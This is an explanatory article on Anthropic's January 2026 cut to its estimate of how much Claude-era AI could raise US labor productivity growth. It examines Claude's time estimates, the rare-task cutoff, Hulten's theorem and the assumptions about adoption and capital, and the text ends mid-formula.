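# Anthropic's January 2026 cut to its estimate of AI productivity gains

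## What Anthropic changed and the terms needed to follow it

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, lowered its estimate of how much AI could raise productivity in the United States. In November 2025, it had estimated that the AI models of the time could raise annual growth in US labor productivity (what workers produce per hour) by 1.8 percentage points for a decade. The revised estimate is 1.2 points based on conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat product, and 1.0 point based on traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API).

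Anthropic cut the estimate because Claude often fails at tasks. The November calculation counted the full time saved on each task, as if Claude always succeeded. For the January version, Anthropic (2026) multiplied each task's saving by the share of cases in which Claude, acting as judge, rated the task a success. Below, "baseline estimate" refers to the 1.8 points, and "success-adjusted estimates" refers to the 1.2 and 1.0 points.

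### How large the cut was

Anthropic says the adjustment "roughly halves" the gains, from 1.8 to about 1.0 points. That slightly overstates the drop in the API figure and poorly describes the drop in the Claude.ai figure, which fell by a third.

| Points added to annual US labor productivity growth | Claude.ai sample | API sample |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline estimate | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Success-adjusted estimate | 1.2 | 1.0 |
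| Cut, in percentage points | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cut, as a share of the baseline | 33% | 44% |

Because Anthropic rounds to one decimal place, the true API cut could be anywhere from about 40% to 49%, but not as much as half. In a summary posted the same day, Anthropic (2026) described the same numbers as a fall of "about one-third" on Claude.ai and "slightly more" on the API. The percentage-point figures are safer to use, since the same 0.8-point cut is described as roughly a half in one place and slightly more than a third in another.

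### Percent, percentage points and two kinds of productivity

Labor productivity is output divided by hours worked, or by the number of workers. Economists usually quote its growth rate. If that rate goes from 2% to 3% a year, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 50 percent, so descriptions of a change need to specify which measure they use.

Percent and percentage points are easy to confuse here because two different figures are both 1.8. US labor productivity has grown by an average of 1.8% a year since 2019, according to the November study, *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025). Tamkin and McCrory calculate that AI could add another 1.8 percentage points, for a total of 3.6% a year, which is why Anthropic could speak of growth doubling. If AI had raised the growth rate by 1.8 *percent*, the rate would have gone from 1.8% to only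 about 1.83%. Tamkin and McCrory write "1.8%" for the increase, while Anthropic used the clearer "percentage points" in January.

If an hour of work yields $100 of output today, growth of 1.8% a year raises that to about $120 after ten years. Adding the baseline estimate of AI's contribution to that growth rate raises the result to about $142. Adding the success-adjusted estimate instead raises it to about $134 for Claude.ai or $132 for the API. The revision therefore removes between $8 and $11 of the roughly $23 that AI would have added by the tenth year.

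The November study also includes a figure of 1.1 for total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that neither more labor nor more capital explains. For example, suppose ten people in a bakery bake 1,000 loaves a day. The owner buys another oven, and the same ten people now bake 1,100, so labor productivity has risen by 10%. If the oven accounts for 60 of the extra 100 loaves, the other 40 come from better ways of working, and TFP has risen by 4%.

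Tamkin and McCrory convert labor productivity growth to TFP growth by multiplying it by 0.6, the share of national income that goes to labor. Their 1.8 points of labor productivity growth a year and roughly 1.1 points of TFP growth (1.8 times 0.6 is 1.08) therefore describe the same result. For comparison, they put average TFP growth at 0.7% a year from 2015 to 2024 and 1.6% from 1995 to 2004. Multiplying the success-adjusted estimates by 0.6 would give about 0.7 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API.

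### The two publications

Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic wrote the November study. The PDF is dated 5 November 2025, and the web page, Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), is dated 25 November. The study used Claude to estimate how long each task in 100,000 Claude.ai conversations would take a person with and without AI.

Anthropic revised the estimate on 15 January 2026 in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), which introduced new measurements of how people use Claude, including the success rate. Tamkin and McCrory, who had published the first estimate in November, helped discount it. McCrory was a lead author of the report with Ruth Appel and Maxim Massenkoff, and Tamkin was a co-author. In November, Tamkin and McCrory had warned that they could not count the time people spend checking Claude's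 work outside the conversation, so their estimates might overstate the current effect.

### The Economic Index and its samples

The January publication was the fourth report of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on the tasks, occupations and places in which people use Claude. Anthropic began the series in February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) gave the case for the series, which is that only the companies that provide AI can see directly what people do with it. The drawback is that the data cover only one company's customers, and that company has a commercial interest in the result.

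For the fourth report, Anthropic drew two samples from the week of 13 to 20 November 2025. The Claude.ai sample contains one million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans. The API sample contains one million records, each a single prompt with Claude's response. Some of these records come from the middle of a longer exchange, and Anthropic cannot link them to the rest of it.

Anthropic calls the Claude.ai sample consumer data and the API sample enterprise data, but the labels are approximate. Claude classified 46% of the Claude.ai conversations as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal, and it classified 74% of API use as work. Computer and mathematical tasks, which include software work, make up about a third of the Claude.ai sample and nearly half of the API sample.

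Most of this usage ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of it predates the release of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. By September 2026, Anthropic's latest model was Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*.

Anthropic relates conversations to the economy by matching each one to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the work tasks of every occupation. A travel agent's tasks, for example, include planning and selling tour packages and collecting payment. The match links a conversation to an occupation, and so to the number of people who do that job and what they earn. More than 3,000 different O*NET tasks appeared on Claude.ai. The most common task in both samples was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about 10% of API records.

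The categories are broad. Anthropic gives the example of debugging, which can mean fixing one small function or overhauling a whole codebase.

The November estimate did not use API data, so Anthropic first recalculated the baseline on each of the new samples. It got 1.8 points both times. For Claude.ai this was partly by design, because Anthropic chose its cutoff for rare tasks to reproduce the earlier result. Still, within each sample the before and after figures come from the same conversations or records, so the cut in the table was not caused by a change of data.

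### A conditional calculation

Tamkin and McCrory assume that AI models stay at their late-2025 level, that people use them only for the tasks in the sample, and that the entire US economy adopts AI for those tasks within ten years.

The two assumptions err in opposite directions, and neither is a forecast. Models have kept improving, which would push the true effect up, but adoption may be slow or uneven, which would pull it down. Tamkin and McCrory write that their 1.8-point figure "isn't a prediction of the future". They suggest it could be an approximate lower bound as models progress, though uneven adoption might reduce the gains in the short term. The January revision keeps both assumptions and corrects the estimate of how much late-2025 models achieve on the tasks people already bring to them.

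*What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's web page for an interactive scenario tool, describes the Economic Index as a measure of how people use AI now and the tool as a way of looking ahead. The tool comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), which models a modest, a substantial and an extreme path for the US economy up to 2030. Nolan reports that Anthropic does not say which path is more likely.

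### "Double" in November, "half" in January

TIME, which saw the November study before its release, reported that current AI models could double US labor productivity growth from its average since 2019. The arithmetic is right, because the average was 1.8% and the study estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points. But TIME also told readers to take the numbers "with a large pinch of salt", for example because the calculation assumes workers spend all the time they save on more work.

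The article presents the TFP figure of 1.1 as close to what AI could contribute to overall economic growth, but then quotes McCrory as saying that in such models labor productivity growth would typically be GDP growth. If total hours of work stay the same, output and output per hour grow at the same rate, so McCrory's reasoning implies 1.8 points of GDP growth, not 1.1.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* mistakenly described AI as raising productivity growth to 1.8% a year, rather than by 1.8 percentage points. The two are easy to confuse because growth had already averaged 1.8% since 2019, so raising it to 1.8% would mean no change.

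In January, The Decoder ran the headline *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. This matches Anthropic's phrase "roughly halves", though the article correctly gives the new range as 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. It also gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 points after a further adjustment for tasks that a job needs and that AI does not speed up. The word "forecasts" is wrong because Anthropic had expressly declined to call its calculation a prediction.

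The doubling reported in November and the halving reported in January apply to different quantities, so the second does not cancel the first. TIME's "doubling" describes the whole growth rate, which would rise from 1.8% to 3.6%. The Decoder's "half" describes only the part that AI adds. After the revision, the growth rate would be 2.8% or 3.0%, which is 17% to 22% below 3.6% but still well above 1.8%.

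Other coverage did not mention the revision. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), for example, led with employment. It did report McCrory's observation behind the lower productivity figures, that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people bring to it.

The older baseline estimate is still in use, including at Anthropic. The company's June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026), gives no new figure for the whole economy. In September 2026 McCrory, by then Anthropic's chief economist, spoke at a Harvard forum. According to Zhao (2026), in a Chinese-language account of the event titled *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the "AI Future"*, McCrory said that current models and patterns of use could raise labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. Zhao does not mention any reduction for failure. The Harvard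 Crimson also covered the forum, in *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Anthropic never withdrew the baseline estimate, and in January it presented the success adjustment as a response to one criticism of that estimate.

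## Time savings estimated from Claude conversations

The baseline estimate and both success-adjusted estimates start from Claude's judgments about time. For the November study, Claude estimated from each of the 100,000 transcripts how long the work took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. Anthropic did not time anyone at work. In January, Appel and colleagues asked Claude the same two questions, with minimal changes.

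### What Anthropic asked Claude

To estimate how long tasks would take without AI, Anthropic showed Claude a conversation and asked how many hours a competent professional would need for the tasks the assistant did. Claude had to assume that this professional already had the necessary skills, background information and tools. It wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then gave a number.

To estimate the time spent with AI, Anthropic asked Claude how many minutes the user spent on the tasks in the conversation. It told Claude to consider the number and complexity of the user's messages, and to allow for time spent reading replies, thinking up questions, reviewing the output and iterating on it. It also told Claude to include time spent outside the conversation running code or carrying out suggestions, if it was directly related to the task.

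The estimate therefore includes some time for checking, but Claude has to infer it from the text. If a user asks three follow-up questions about a spreadsheet formula, Claude can estimate how long the user took to type them and read the answers. But the transcript won't show whether the user then spent 40 minutes testing the formula on last year's accounts.

The two estimates also describe different people. The time without AI is for a hypothetical professional, and the time with AI is for the actual user, who may be a beginner. Anthropic notes that the comparison could understate the true saving, because the prompt leaves out the time it takes to hire a professional and explain the job, or overstate it, because Claude's work may be worse than the professional's.

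### From conversations to tasks

After matching the conversations to O*NET tasks, Anthropic took the median time estimate for each task. It used medians because some estimates were extreme. For example, Claude estimated that some programming tasks would take a person years. Anthropic then averaged the medians to get an overall figure, giving more weight to tasks that appeared in more conversations.

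By this measure, the work in an average conversation would take a professional 1.4 hours and cost about $55 in wages. AI cuts the time by 80% on average, a fivefold speedup. Anthropic also reports time savings of 84% for the median conversation and 81% for the median O*NET task.

Task length varies by occupation. Management tasks, such as selecting investments, average 2.0 hours and $133. Legal tasks average 1.8 hours and $119, and food preparation tasks, such as pricing a menu, average about half an hour and $8.

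Most tasks have savings between 50% and 95%. The speedups in this table follow from the savings that Anthropic reports.

| Work | Time saving | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% | 1.3 |
| Dealing with hardware issues | 56% | 2.3 |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% | 5 |
| Writing invoices, memos and other documents | 87% | 8 |
| Healthcare assistance | 90% | 10 |
| Compiling information from reports | 95% | 20 |

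Anthropic suggests that AI saves little time on checking diagnostic images because experts already do it quickly, but that AI can read reports and extract information from them much faster than people can. Small differences between high percentages matter, because going from a 90% time saving to a 95% saving doubles the speedup.

Anthropic's most extreme example is curriculum development. Claude estimated that the work would take a professional 4.5 hours and that the user spent 11 minutes, a time saving of 96% and a speedup of about 25 times. At teachers' average wage, the 4.5 hours would have cost $115.

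If the teacher spends another half hour after the chat correcting the material and fitting it to the class, the total rises to 41 minutes. The saving is still 85%, but the speedup falls from about 25 to less than 7. Anthropic's growth calculation uses the logarithm of the speedup, so the calculated gain from this task falls by about 40%.

### Why the January average is 3.1 hours

Appel and colleagues put the average time without AI at 3.1 hours, more than twice the November figure. The work people brought to Claude.ai is unlikely to have doubled in length that quickly, so the two publications probably use different kinds of average.

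Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January release lists the mean and the median across all conversations as separate statistics, and the 3.1 hours appears to be the mean. A mean counts every outlier at its full value, unlike November's average of medians. If Claude estimates 1 hour for each of four conversations and 11 hours for a fifth, the median is 1 hour and the mean is 3. The new sample and altered prompts may also explain some of the gap.

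This makes it risky to compare savings across the two publications. Dividing 3.1 hours by January's average time with AI, 15.4 minutes, gives a speedup of 12, or a saving of 92%, compared with 80% in November. If the explanation above is right, much of that increase comes from the change of average. Comparisons within the newer series are safer. For instance, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the average time without AI fell by only about two minutes between November and February.

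### How well Claude estimates time

In the first of two tests of the estimates, Anthropic reworded the question, for example by changing "employee with appropriate skills" to "skilled professional". It ran each version on 1,800 conversations whose users had agreed to share them. The exact wording had little effect, as the answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But this test would not detect a consistent error, such as always doubling the true time.

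The harder test used 1,000 software tickets from open-source projects. A ticket is a short description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. Developers had recorded an advance estimate and the actual time for each one. Claude saw only the title and description, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took.

| Correlation with the time recorded | Developers | Claude | Claude, given ten solved examples |
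|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the tasks (Spearman) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Logarithm of the times (Pearson) | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The Spearman correlation measures only how well the estimates rank the tasks from shortest to longest. The Pearson correlation also reflects how much longer one task is than another. Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse than the developers, which is fair for the ranking, but the gap in the Pearson correlations is wide. Squaring them shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in the logarithm of the recorded times, and Claude's for about 21%.

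Claude's estimates may be more accurate for conversations than for the tickets, because it sees the whole conversation and reasons before it answers. For the tickets, Anthropic asked it for only a number. But the tickets were all software tasks, and Claude's estimates may be less accurate for other work, such as a lawyer's or a manager's.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) provides some evidence on full transcripts. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, used 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It had another model, GPT-5, estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work. GPT-5's estimates had a logarithmic correlation of 0.83 with 34 estimates by METR staff.

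METR compares that with Claude's 0.46 to 0.48 on the tickets, but GPT-5 had an easier test. It had access to the code each session produced, and METR checked its answers against people's estimates rather than recorded times. Even so, its time estimates were typically off by a factor of two to three, and most were too high.

Both of Anthropic's tests concern how long tasks take without AI. Anthropic doesn't report checking its estimates of the time users spent with AI against measured times, although the speedup depends just as much on them. METR did better here by using the times at which people typed. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which a staff member had typed at least one message. This method still misses long stretches of silent reading or testing.

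### How the order can be right and the saving wrong

On the software tickets, Claude also overestimated how long short tasks took and underestimated long ones, so its estimates covered a narrower range than the real times. Anthropic concludes that the true differences between tasks may be larger than it reports, and that the estimates are useful for comparing tasks or tracking changes over time. The growth calculation, however, depends on the size of each gain as well as the order.

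In an invented example, three tasks actually take 10, 60 and 360 minutes without AI, and 10 minutes each with it. Claude estimates that the shortest would take 20 minutes without AI and the longest 180.

| True time without AI | Claude's estimate | True saving | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 0% | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 83% | 83% |
| 360 minutes | 180 minutes | 97% | 94% |
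| Average | | 60% | 76% |

Claude ranks the tasks in the right order, so the Spearman correlation would be 1, but the average estimated saving is still 16 percentage points too high. Overestimating the short task's length raises its estimated saving from zero to 50%, while underestimating the long task's length barely lowers a saving that was already close to 100%.

For speedups, however, Claude has doubled one and halved another, so the errors cancel on a logarithmic scale. They cancel only because the example has as many short tasks as long ones. In a sample with mostly short tasks, the average gain would be too high even on this scale. Anthropic found that Claude overestimates more often than it underestimates, which would also raise the average.

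### What happens after the chat

Even perfect estimates of the time spent in a conversation would leave out the work that follows it. Besides checking Claude's output, which Tamkin and McCrory warned about, people may have to finish it or return to the same work in later sessions. Anthropic offers this as one possible reason randomized trials have usually found smaller savings.

The conversations are so short that leaving out even a modest amount of users' time can greatly change the estimated speedup. Claude estimated that the average user in the January sample spent about 15 minutes with the model. Another 15 minutes of checking would halve the speedup.

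The API sample shows even less of the work, and the estimated time with AI averages only 5 minutes. Speedups look higher in the API data than on Claude.ai, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction to single exchanges could be one reason.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that checking AI work can take far more than a few minutes. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck, and they describe employees building tools to track the agents' work. The figure does not apply to 2025 chats, because it comes from agents that worked for long stretches in 2026 at a company organized around AI. It does suggest that the hidden part of the work grows as people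 delegate more. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into what happens outside user sessions, and it began surveying users directly.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Claude saves a person time on a task only if they would otherwise have done it, and often they would not have. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude's help would not have been done otherwise. For one METR staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

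Suppose Claude helps a programmer build a small tool in half an hour that would have taken two days by hand. If the programmer would never have spent two days on it, AI has not saved two days. The tool was presumably worth at least half an hour of the programmer's time but less than two days, and the transcript doesn't show where in that range its value lies. The research group Epoch AI makes the same point about its own estimates for software engineers, which it treats as an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less, or built something different.

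Appel and colleagues had Claude judge whether users could have done their tasks alone, and it judged that they could in 88% of Claude.ai conversations. But being able to do a task doesn't mean a user would have done it without Claude. For example, few people would write a 20-page travel plan themselves, even though many could.

METR's estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven staff members, and METR calls them a soft upper bound on the true gain. It had told GPT-5 to count failed work as zero, so its results already include the kind of discount for failure that Anthropic added in January. METR still thinks the estimates are too high, partly because its staff specialize and would have finished their own tasks sooner than a generic engineer. When it asked several of them how much Claude Code had sped up their work that day, they all gave lower figures than the transcript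 estimates.

### Which tasks reach Claude

Anthropic recognizes that people tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to handle well, so time savings measured in conversations can't be applied to a whole working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings with no speedup. Over the whole day, the researcher gets through 2.5 times as much work.

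The same selection happens within a single O*NET task. A lawyer might give Claude the routine contracts and keep the difficult ones. Anthropic's calculation uses the savings in its sample as the average for every instance of a task, so the savings on routine contracts would be taken as the average for all contracts.

Only 46% of Claude.ai use in the January sample was for work. The November estimate predates that classification and includes conversations of every kind, all valued at professional wages.

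The personal conversations may not inflate the savings. Appel and colleagues report on a group of requests about managing personal life, only 17% of which were for work. These tasks averaged 1.8 hours without AI and 14.7 minutes with it, about a sevenfold speedup. For software development requests, 64% of which were for work, the averages imply about a twelvefold speedup.

Coursework is harder to defend as a stand-in for paid work. Educational instruction is the second-largest category on Claude.ai, at 15% of conversations. Appel and colleagues say it consists mostly of help with coursework and review, along with writing teaching materials. O*NET lists those tasks under teaching occupations, so the method can count time a student saves on an assignment as time saved by a teacher.

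## How time savings on tasks became 1.8 points of annual growth

Anthropic estimated the productivity gain for the whole economy by weighting the gain on each task by the task's economic importance and adding up the results. The weighting is needed because the tasks people bring to Claude are only part of the work Americans do, so cutting the time for a task by 80% doesn't make the economy five times as productive. The method relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

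### Hulten's theorem

When one producer becomes slightly more efficient, national TFP rises by the producer's percentage gain multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) uses the examples of Walmart and the electricity industry, which each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. If either became 1% more efficient, national TFP would rise by about 0.04%.

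Nothing else about the producer matters, such as who its suppliers are or how easily its customers could buy something else. The theorem assumes that markets are competitive and free of distortions such as monopoly pricing, so that prices reflect what goods are worth and workers and machines are already where they produce the most. Moving them after a small improvement therefore adds almost nothing, and only the direct gain counts. The improvement must be small because a large one can change the producer's share of the economy.

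Tasks have no sales, so their weights have to come from spending. Baqaee and Farhi explain that when a producer gets better at using one input, the right weight for that gain is its spending on the input as a share of GDP. For a task that people do, that spending is the wages paid for the time it takes. Anthropic took its version of the rule from a 2024 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu.

### The formula

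Anthropic multiplied three numbers for each task and added up the results:

Gain in output per worker = the sum, over all tasks, of (occupation's share of US wages) × (task's share of the occupation's working time) × ln(speedup)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The sum is the total gain, and Anthropic spread it over ten years to get 1.8 points a year.

Suppose an occupation earns 2% of all US wages, its workers spend 23% of their time on one task, and AI makes that task five times as fast. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, and 0.02 × 0.23 × 1.61 is 0.0074. This speedup therefore raises output per worker across the economy by 0.74% over the decade, or about 0.07 points a year. About 24 such speedups would add up to 1.8 points a year.

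The same arithmetic can be used to find how much work AI would have to speed up to produce this gain. A gain of 1.8 points a year for ten years is 18 points. If AI made every affected task exactly five times as fast, those tasks would have to make up about 11% of US work, weighted by wages (0.18 divided by 1.61, the natural log of 5). With speedups of 9 to 12, which Appel and colleagues found for Claude.ai prompts at high school and college level, 7% to 8% would be enough. These figures are also only illustrations, because actual speedups vary widely from task to task.

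### Why Anthropic used logarithms

There are several ways to express how much faster a task has become. They give nearly the same number for small changes, but very different numbers for the large changes that Claude estimated.

| Speedup | Time saved | Logarithm of the speedup | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.69 | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 1.61 | 400% |
| 10 | 90% | 2.30 | 900% |

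Logarithms are useful here because successive gains add up. If a task becomes twice as fast and then twice as fast again, it is four times as fast, and the logarithm of its speed has risen by 0.69 each time. Percentage time savings don't add up this way, since saving 50% twice saves 75% in total. Hulten's theorem is also stated in terms of changes in logarithms.

Acemoglu used the share of time saved instead. Adhikari (2026) points out in *The AI Productivity Gap* that this method is accurate for small speedups but understates the gains from large ones. Acemoglu drew on two experiments with an average time saving of 27%. The logarithm for that saving is 0.31, so the choice of method makes little difference there. For a fivefold speedup, however, the logarithm is twice the time saving. If all the affected tasks had that speedup, measuring the gains by time saved would reduce Anthropic's 1.8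 points to 0.9.

Using the increase in speed gives a much larger estimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a study of AI-assisted consulting, data analysis and management tasks, multiplies the share of tasks AI can do (19.9%) by a productivity boost of 175% and a labor share of 57%, which gives a gain of about 20% over ten years. If a boost of 175% means that people work 2.75 times as fast, the logarithm of 2.75 is about 1.01, and using that in place of 175% would give a gain of between 11% and 12%.

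Anthropic's measure is the standard one for Hulten's theorem, and it gives a more conservative estimate than percentage increases would. But with speedups this large, the choice of measure alone can double or halve the result.

### Claude's estimates of the working week

Anthropic calculated the wage shares from official US statistics for May 2024. For each occupation, it multiplied the number of workers by their average wage and divided the result by total US wages.

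Anthropic got the time shares by giving Claude the name of an occupation and the full list of its O*NET tasks, and asking how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each. It told Claude that the hours didn't need to add up to 40, because Anthropic would rescale them afterwards. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting programs, with smaller shares for testing, documentation and meetings.

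Rescaling spreads the whole working week over the tasks that O*NET lists. Suppose a worker spends 30 hours a week on listed tasks and 10 on unlisted work. A listed task that takes 6 hours is 15% of the real week but 20% of the rescaled one, so its contribution to growth would be a third too high. Anthropic acknowledges that O*NET's descriptions omit much of what matters in a job, such as relationships and judgment under uncertainty, and that its time shares are approximate.

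Errors in the time shares matter more than errors of the same size in the speedups. If Claude estimates a task's share of the week at twice its true value, the task's contribution doubles. If Claude estimates a speedup of 10 when the true figure is 5, the contribution rises by only 43%, because it depends on the logarithm of the speedup. Anthropic's two validation tests covered how long tasks take, but not how workers divide their week.

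### Which occupations drive the result

Software developers account for almost a fifth of the gain in the November study. The last column of the table multiplies the shares Anthropic reported by 1.8 to convert them into percentage points of annual growth.

| Occupation | Share of the total gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 19% | 0.34 |
| General and operations managers | about 6% | 0.11 |
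| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 5% | 0.09 |
| Customer service representatives | 4% | 0.07 |
| Secondary school teachers | 3% | 0.05 |
| All other occupations | about 63% | 1.13 |

Restaurants, healthcare delivery, construction and retail add little, mostly because few of their tasks appear in Claude conversations.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers earn 3% of all US wages. To add the estimated 0.34 points a year, their output per hour would have to slightly more than triple over the decade. If they earn less than 3%, it would have to rise even more. This increase is an average across the whole job, including work for which Anthropic saw no meaningful AI use, such as supervising other engineers.

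General and operations managers rank second because of their share of wages and the time they spend on tasks that appear in the sample. People don't use Claude especially often for management. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that management occupations made up 7% of US employment but only 4% of Claude sessions.

The formula doesn't use the number of conversations about a task, except that a task with none counts as zero. Modifying software to correct errors, the most common task on Claude.ai, appeared in about 60,000 of the million conversations in the January sample, but a task that appeared 200 times counts just as fully. In both cases, the formula applies the task's speedup to every worker in the occupation.

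Anthropic calls it conservative to count tasks missing from the sample as zero. That is true for those tasks, since AI probably helps with some of them. But because each task is counted either in full or not at all, the total depends heavily on the rule for deciding which tasks appear in the sample.

### The cutoff that reproduces 1.8

In November, Anthropic left out any task with fewer than 15 conversations to protect users' privacy. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a task had to make up at least 0.015% of them to be included. The January sample was ten times as large, so the same minimum of 15 would have let in tasks ten times rarer. Because a few tasks account for much of Claude's use and many are rare, this would have added a large number of tasks.

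Appel and colleagues therefore counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million. They say they chose this cutoff because it reproduced the earlier result, and they also report the result without a cutoff.

| Sample | Minimum appearances | Share of the sample | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November, Claude.ai | 15 in 100,000 | 0.015% | 1.8 |
| January, Claude.ai | 200 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 1.8 |
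| January, Claude.ai | 15 in 1,000,000 | 0.0015% | about 5 |

The cutoff is close to November's, which would have been 150 in the larger sample, so it is a sensible way to keep the two estimates comparable. But the matching 1.8 doesn't confirm the earlier estimate, because Anthropic chose the cutoff to get that number. If Claude's time estimates had drifted between the two samples, that choice could have hidden the change.

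The API result is somewhat better evidence, because Appel and colleagues had chosen the minimum of 200 to fit Claude.ai. When they applied it to the million API records, they again got 1.8 points. They explain the match by two differences that roughly cancel out. API customers use Claude for a narrower range of tasks, especially coding, which lowers the total, but the speedups on those tasks are higher. For instance, a speedup of 12 on 7.2% of work adds as much as a speedup of 9 on 8.2%.

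Even so, the two samples are not independent checks. Both results rely on Claude's judgments of how long tasks take with and without AI, and on the same estimates of how workers divide their time. An error in either would affect both results.

### A 3.2-point choice beside a 0.8-point correction

Lowering the cutoff for counting rare tasks from 200 to the minimum of 15 raises the estimate by about 3.2 points. January's correction for failed tasks lowers it by 0.6 points for Claude.ai and 0.8 for the API, so the choice of cutoff changes the estimate at least four times as much. With a uniform fivefold speedup, AI would affect 11% of US work under the cutoff of 200 and 31% under the cutoff of 15.

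There are good reasons to leave out rare tasks. Fifteen conversations in a million could easily be classification errors, and a typical speedup calculated from so few is unreliable. Fifteen conversations are also weak evidence that AI could speed up a task for everyone who does it.

On the other hand, a task may be rare in the sample only because few people do that job. If one occupation has a hundredth as many workers as another, and workers in both use Claude equally often, its tasks will appear about a hundredth as often. Excluding one such occupation hardly changes the total, but excluding hundreds might. A task may also be rare because workers in that field have barely started using AI. Anthropic is estimating what would happen if everyone used AI, so low current usage is a poor reason to count the time savings on those tasks as zero.

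Neither 1.8 nor 5 points is obviously right, although the higher estimate depends on treating the weakest data as reliable. Anthropic reports the January result for only the two cutoffs that produce these estimates, so it isn't clear how quickly the estimate rises between them.

Adhikari's comparison shows how easily the two can get mixed up. Adhikari puts the share of wages that Claude's tasks cover at 18% to 20% and the speedups at 9x to 12x. In Anthropic's formula, those inputs give about 4 to 5 points of growth a year, which is close to the estimate with almost no cutoff and more than twice the 1.8 that Adhikari lists as the result.

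The cutoff also makes it hard to track the estimate over time. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that people were using Claude.ai for more varied purposes. As usage spreads out, more tasks could pass 200 appearances in a million, and the estimate would rise even if Claude had not become better or faster.

The percentage cut in January is probably more reliable than either growth estimate. On Claude.ai, adjusting for Claude's failures removed a third of the estimated gain. If Claude succeeded equally often on the rare tasks, the same adjustment would lower 5 points to about 3.3. The revised estimate of 1.2 points still depends on the cutoff as much as the 1.8 did.

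### Everyone adopts within ten years

Hulten's theorem gives the size of a one-time rise in the level of output, but not how long it takes. Anthropic's calculation implies that output per worker would be a little under 20% higher than without AI. The company assumes that this rise takes ten years, after which the boost to growth would end. The same gain would add 0.9 points a year if it took 20 years, and 3.6 if it took five.

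Anthropic also assumes that by the end of the decade everyone uses AI for every task in the sample. If only workers earning half of US wages did so, and their gains were average, the total would halve. The OECD's 2024 blog post *Miracle or Myth?* treats how fast firms adopt AI separately from how much of their work it could affect. It also lists influences that a simple sum over tasks leaves out, such as links between industries, changes in demand, and frictions in labor and capital markets.

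Acemoglu reduced his estimate because he expected AI to be cost-effective for only about a quarter of the tasks it can do. Anthropic made no such reduction because, Adhikari explains, people who already use Claude for a task have presumably decided that it is worth it. That is reasonable for those users, but AI may not be worthwhile for everyone else in the occupation. A company with thousands of similar contracts may gain a lot from having AI review them, while a lawyer who sees two a year may not find it worth learning how.

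Assuming universal adoption also means assuming that everyone would get the same speedups as people who chose to use Claude. In an Anthropic survey, *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people about tasks that AI is well suited for. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less, a speedup of at least 4, as did 59% of Anthropic's staff. These are impressions and not measurements, but they suggest that a fivefold speedup is not yet typical even among people who use AI at work. If the average speedup were 2 instead of 5, Anthropic's formula would give about 0.8 points a year.

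Anthropic has since stopped treating adoption as fixed in at least one of its models. Users of the scenario tool it released in September 2026 can vary how quickly people take up AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact…* (2026).

### Capital keeps pace

The 1.8 points include 1.08 points of growth in total factor productivity (TFP) plus the effect of investment that AI would encourage. The TFP figure is lower because Hulten's theorem weights each task by its wages as a share of GDP rather than all wages, and labor's share of income is about 0.6.

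To get back to 1.8, Anthropic assumes that businesses respond to higher productivity by investing more, until capital has grown in line with output. A standard model of the economy shows why this means dividing by 0.6. If capital has a weight of 0.4 in production, then

growth in output per worker = TFP growth + 0.4 × growth in capital per worker

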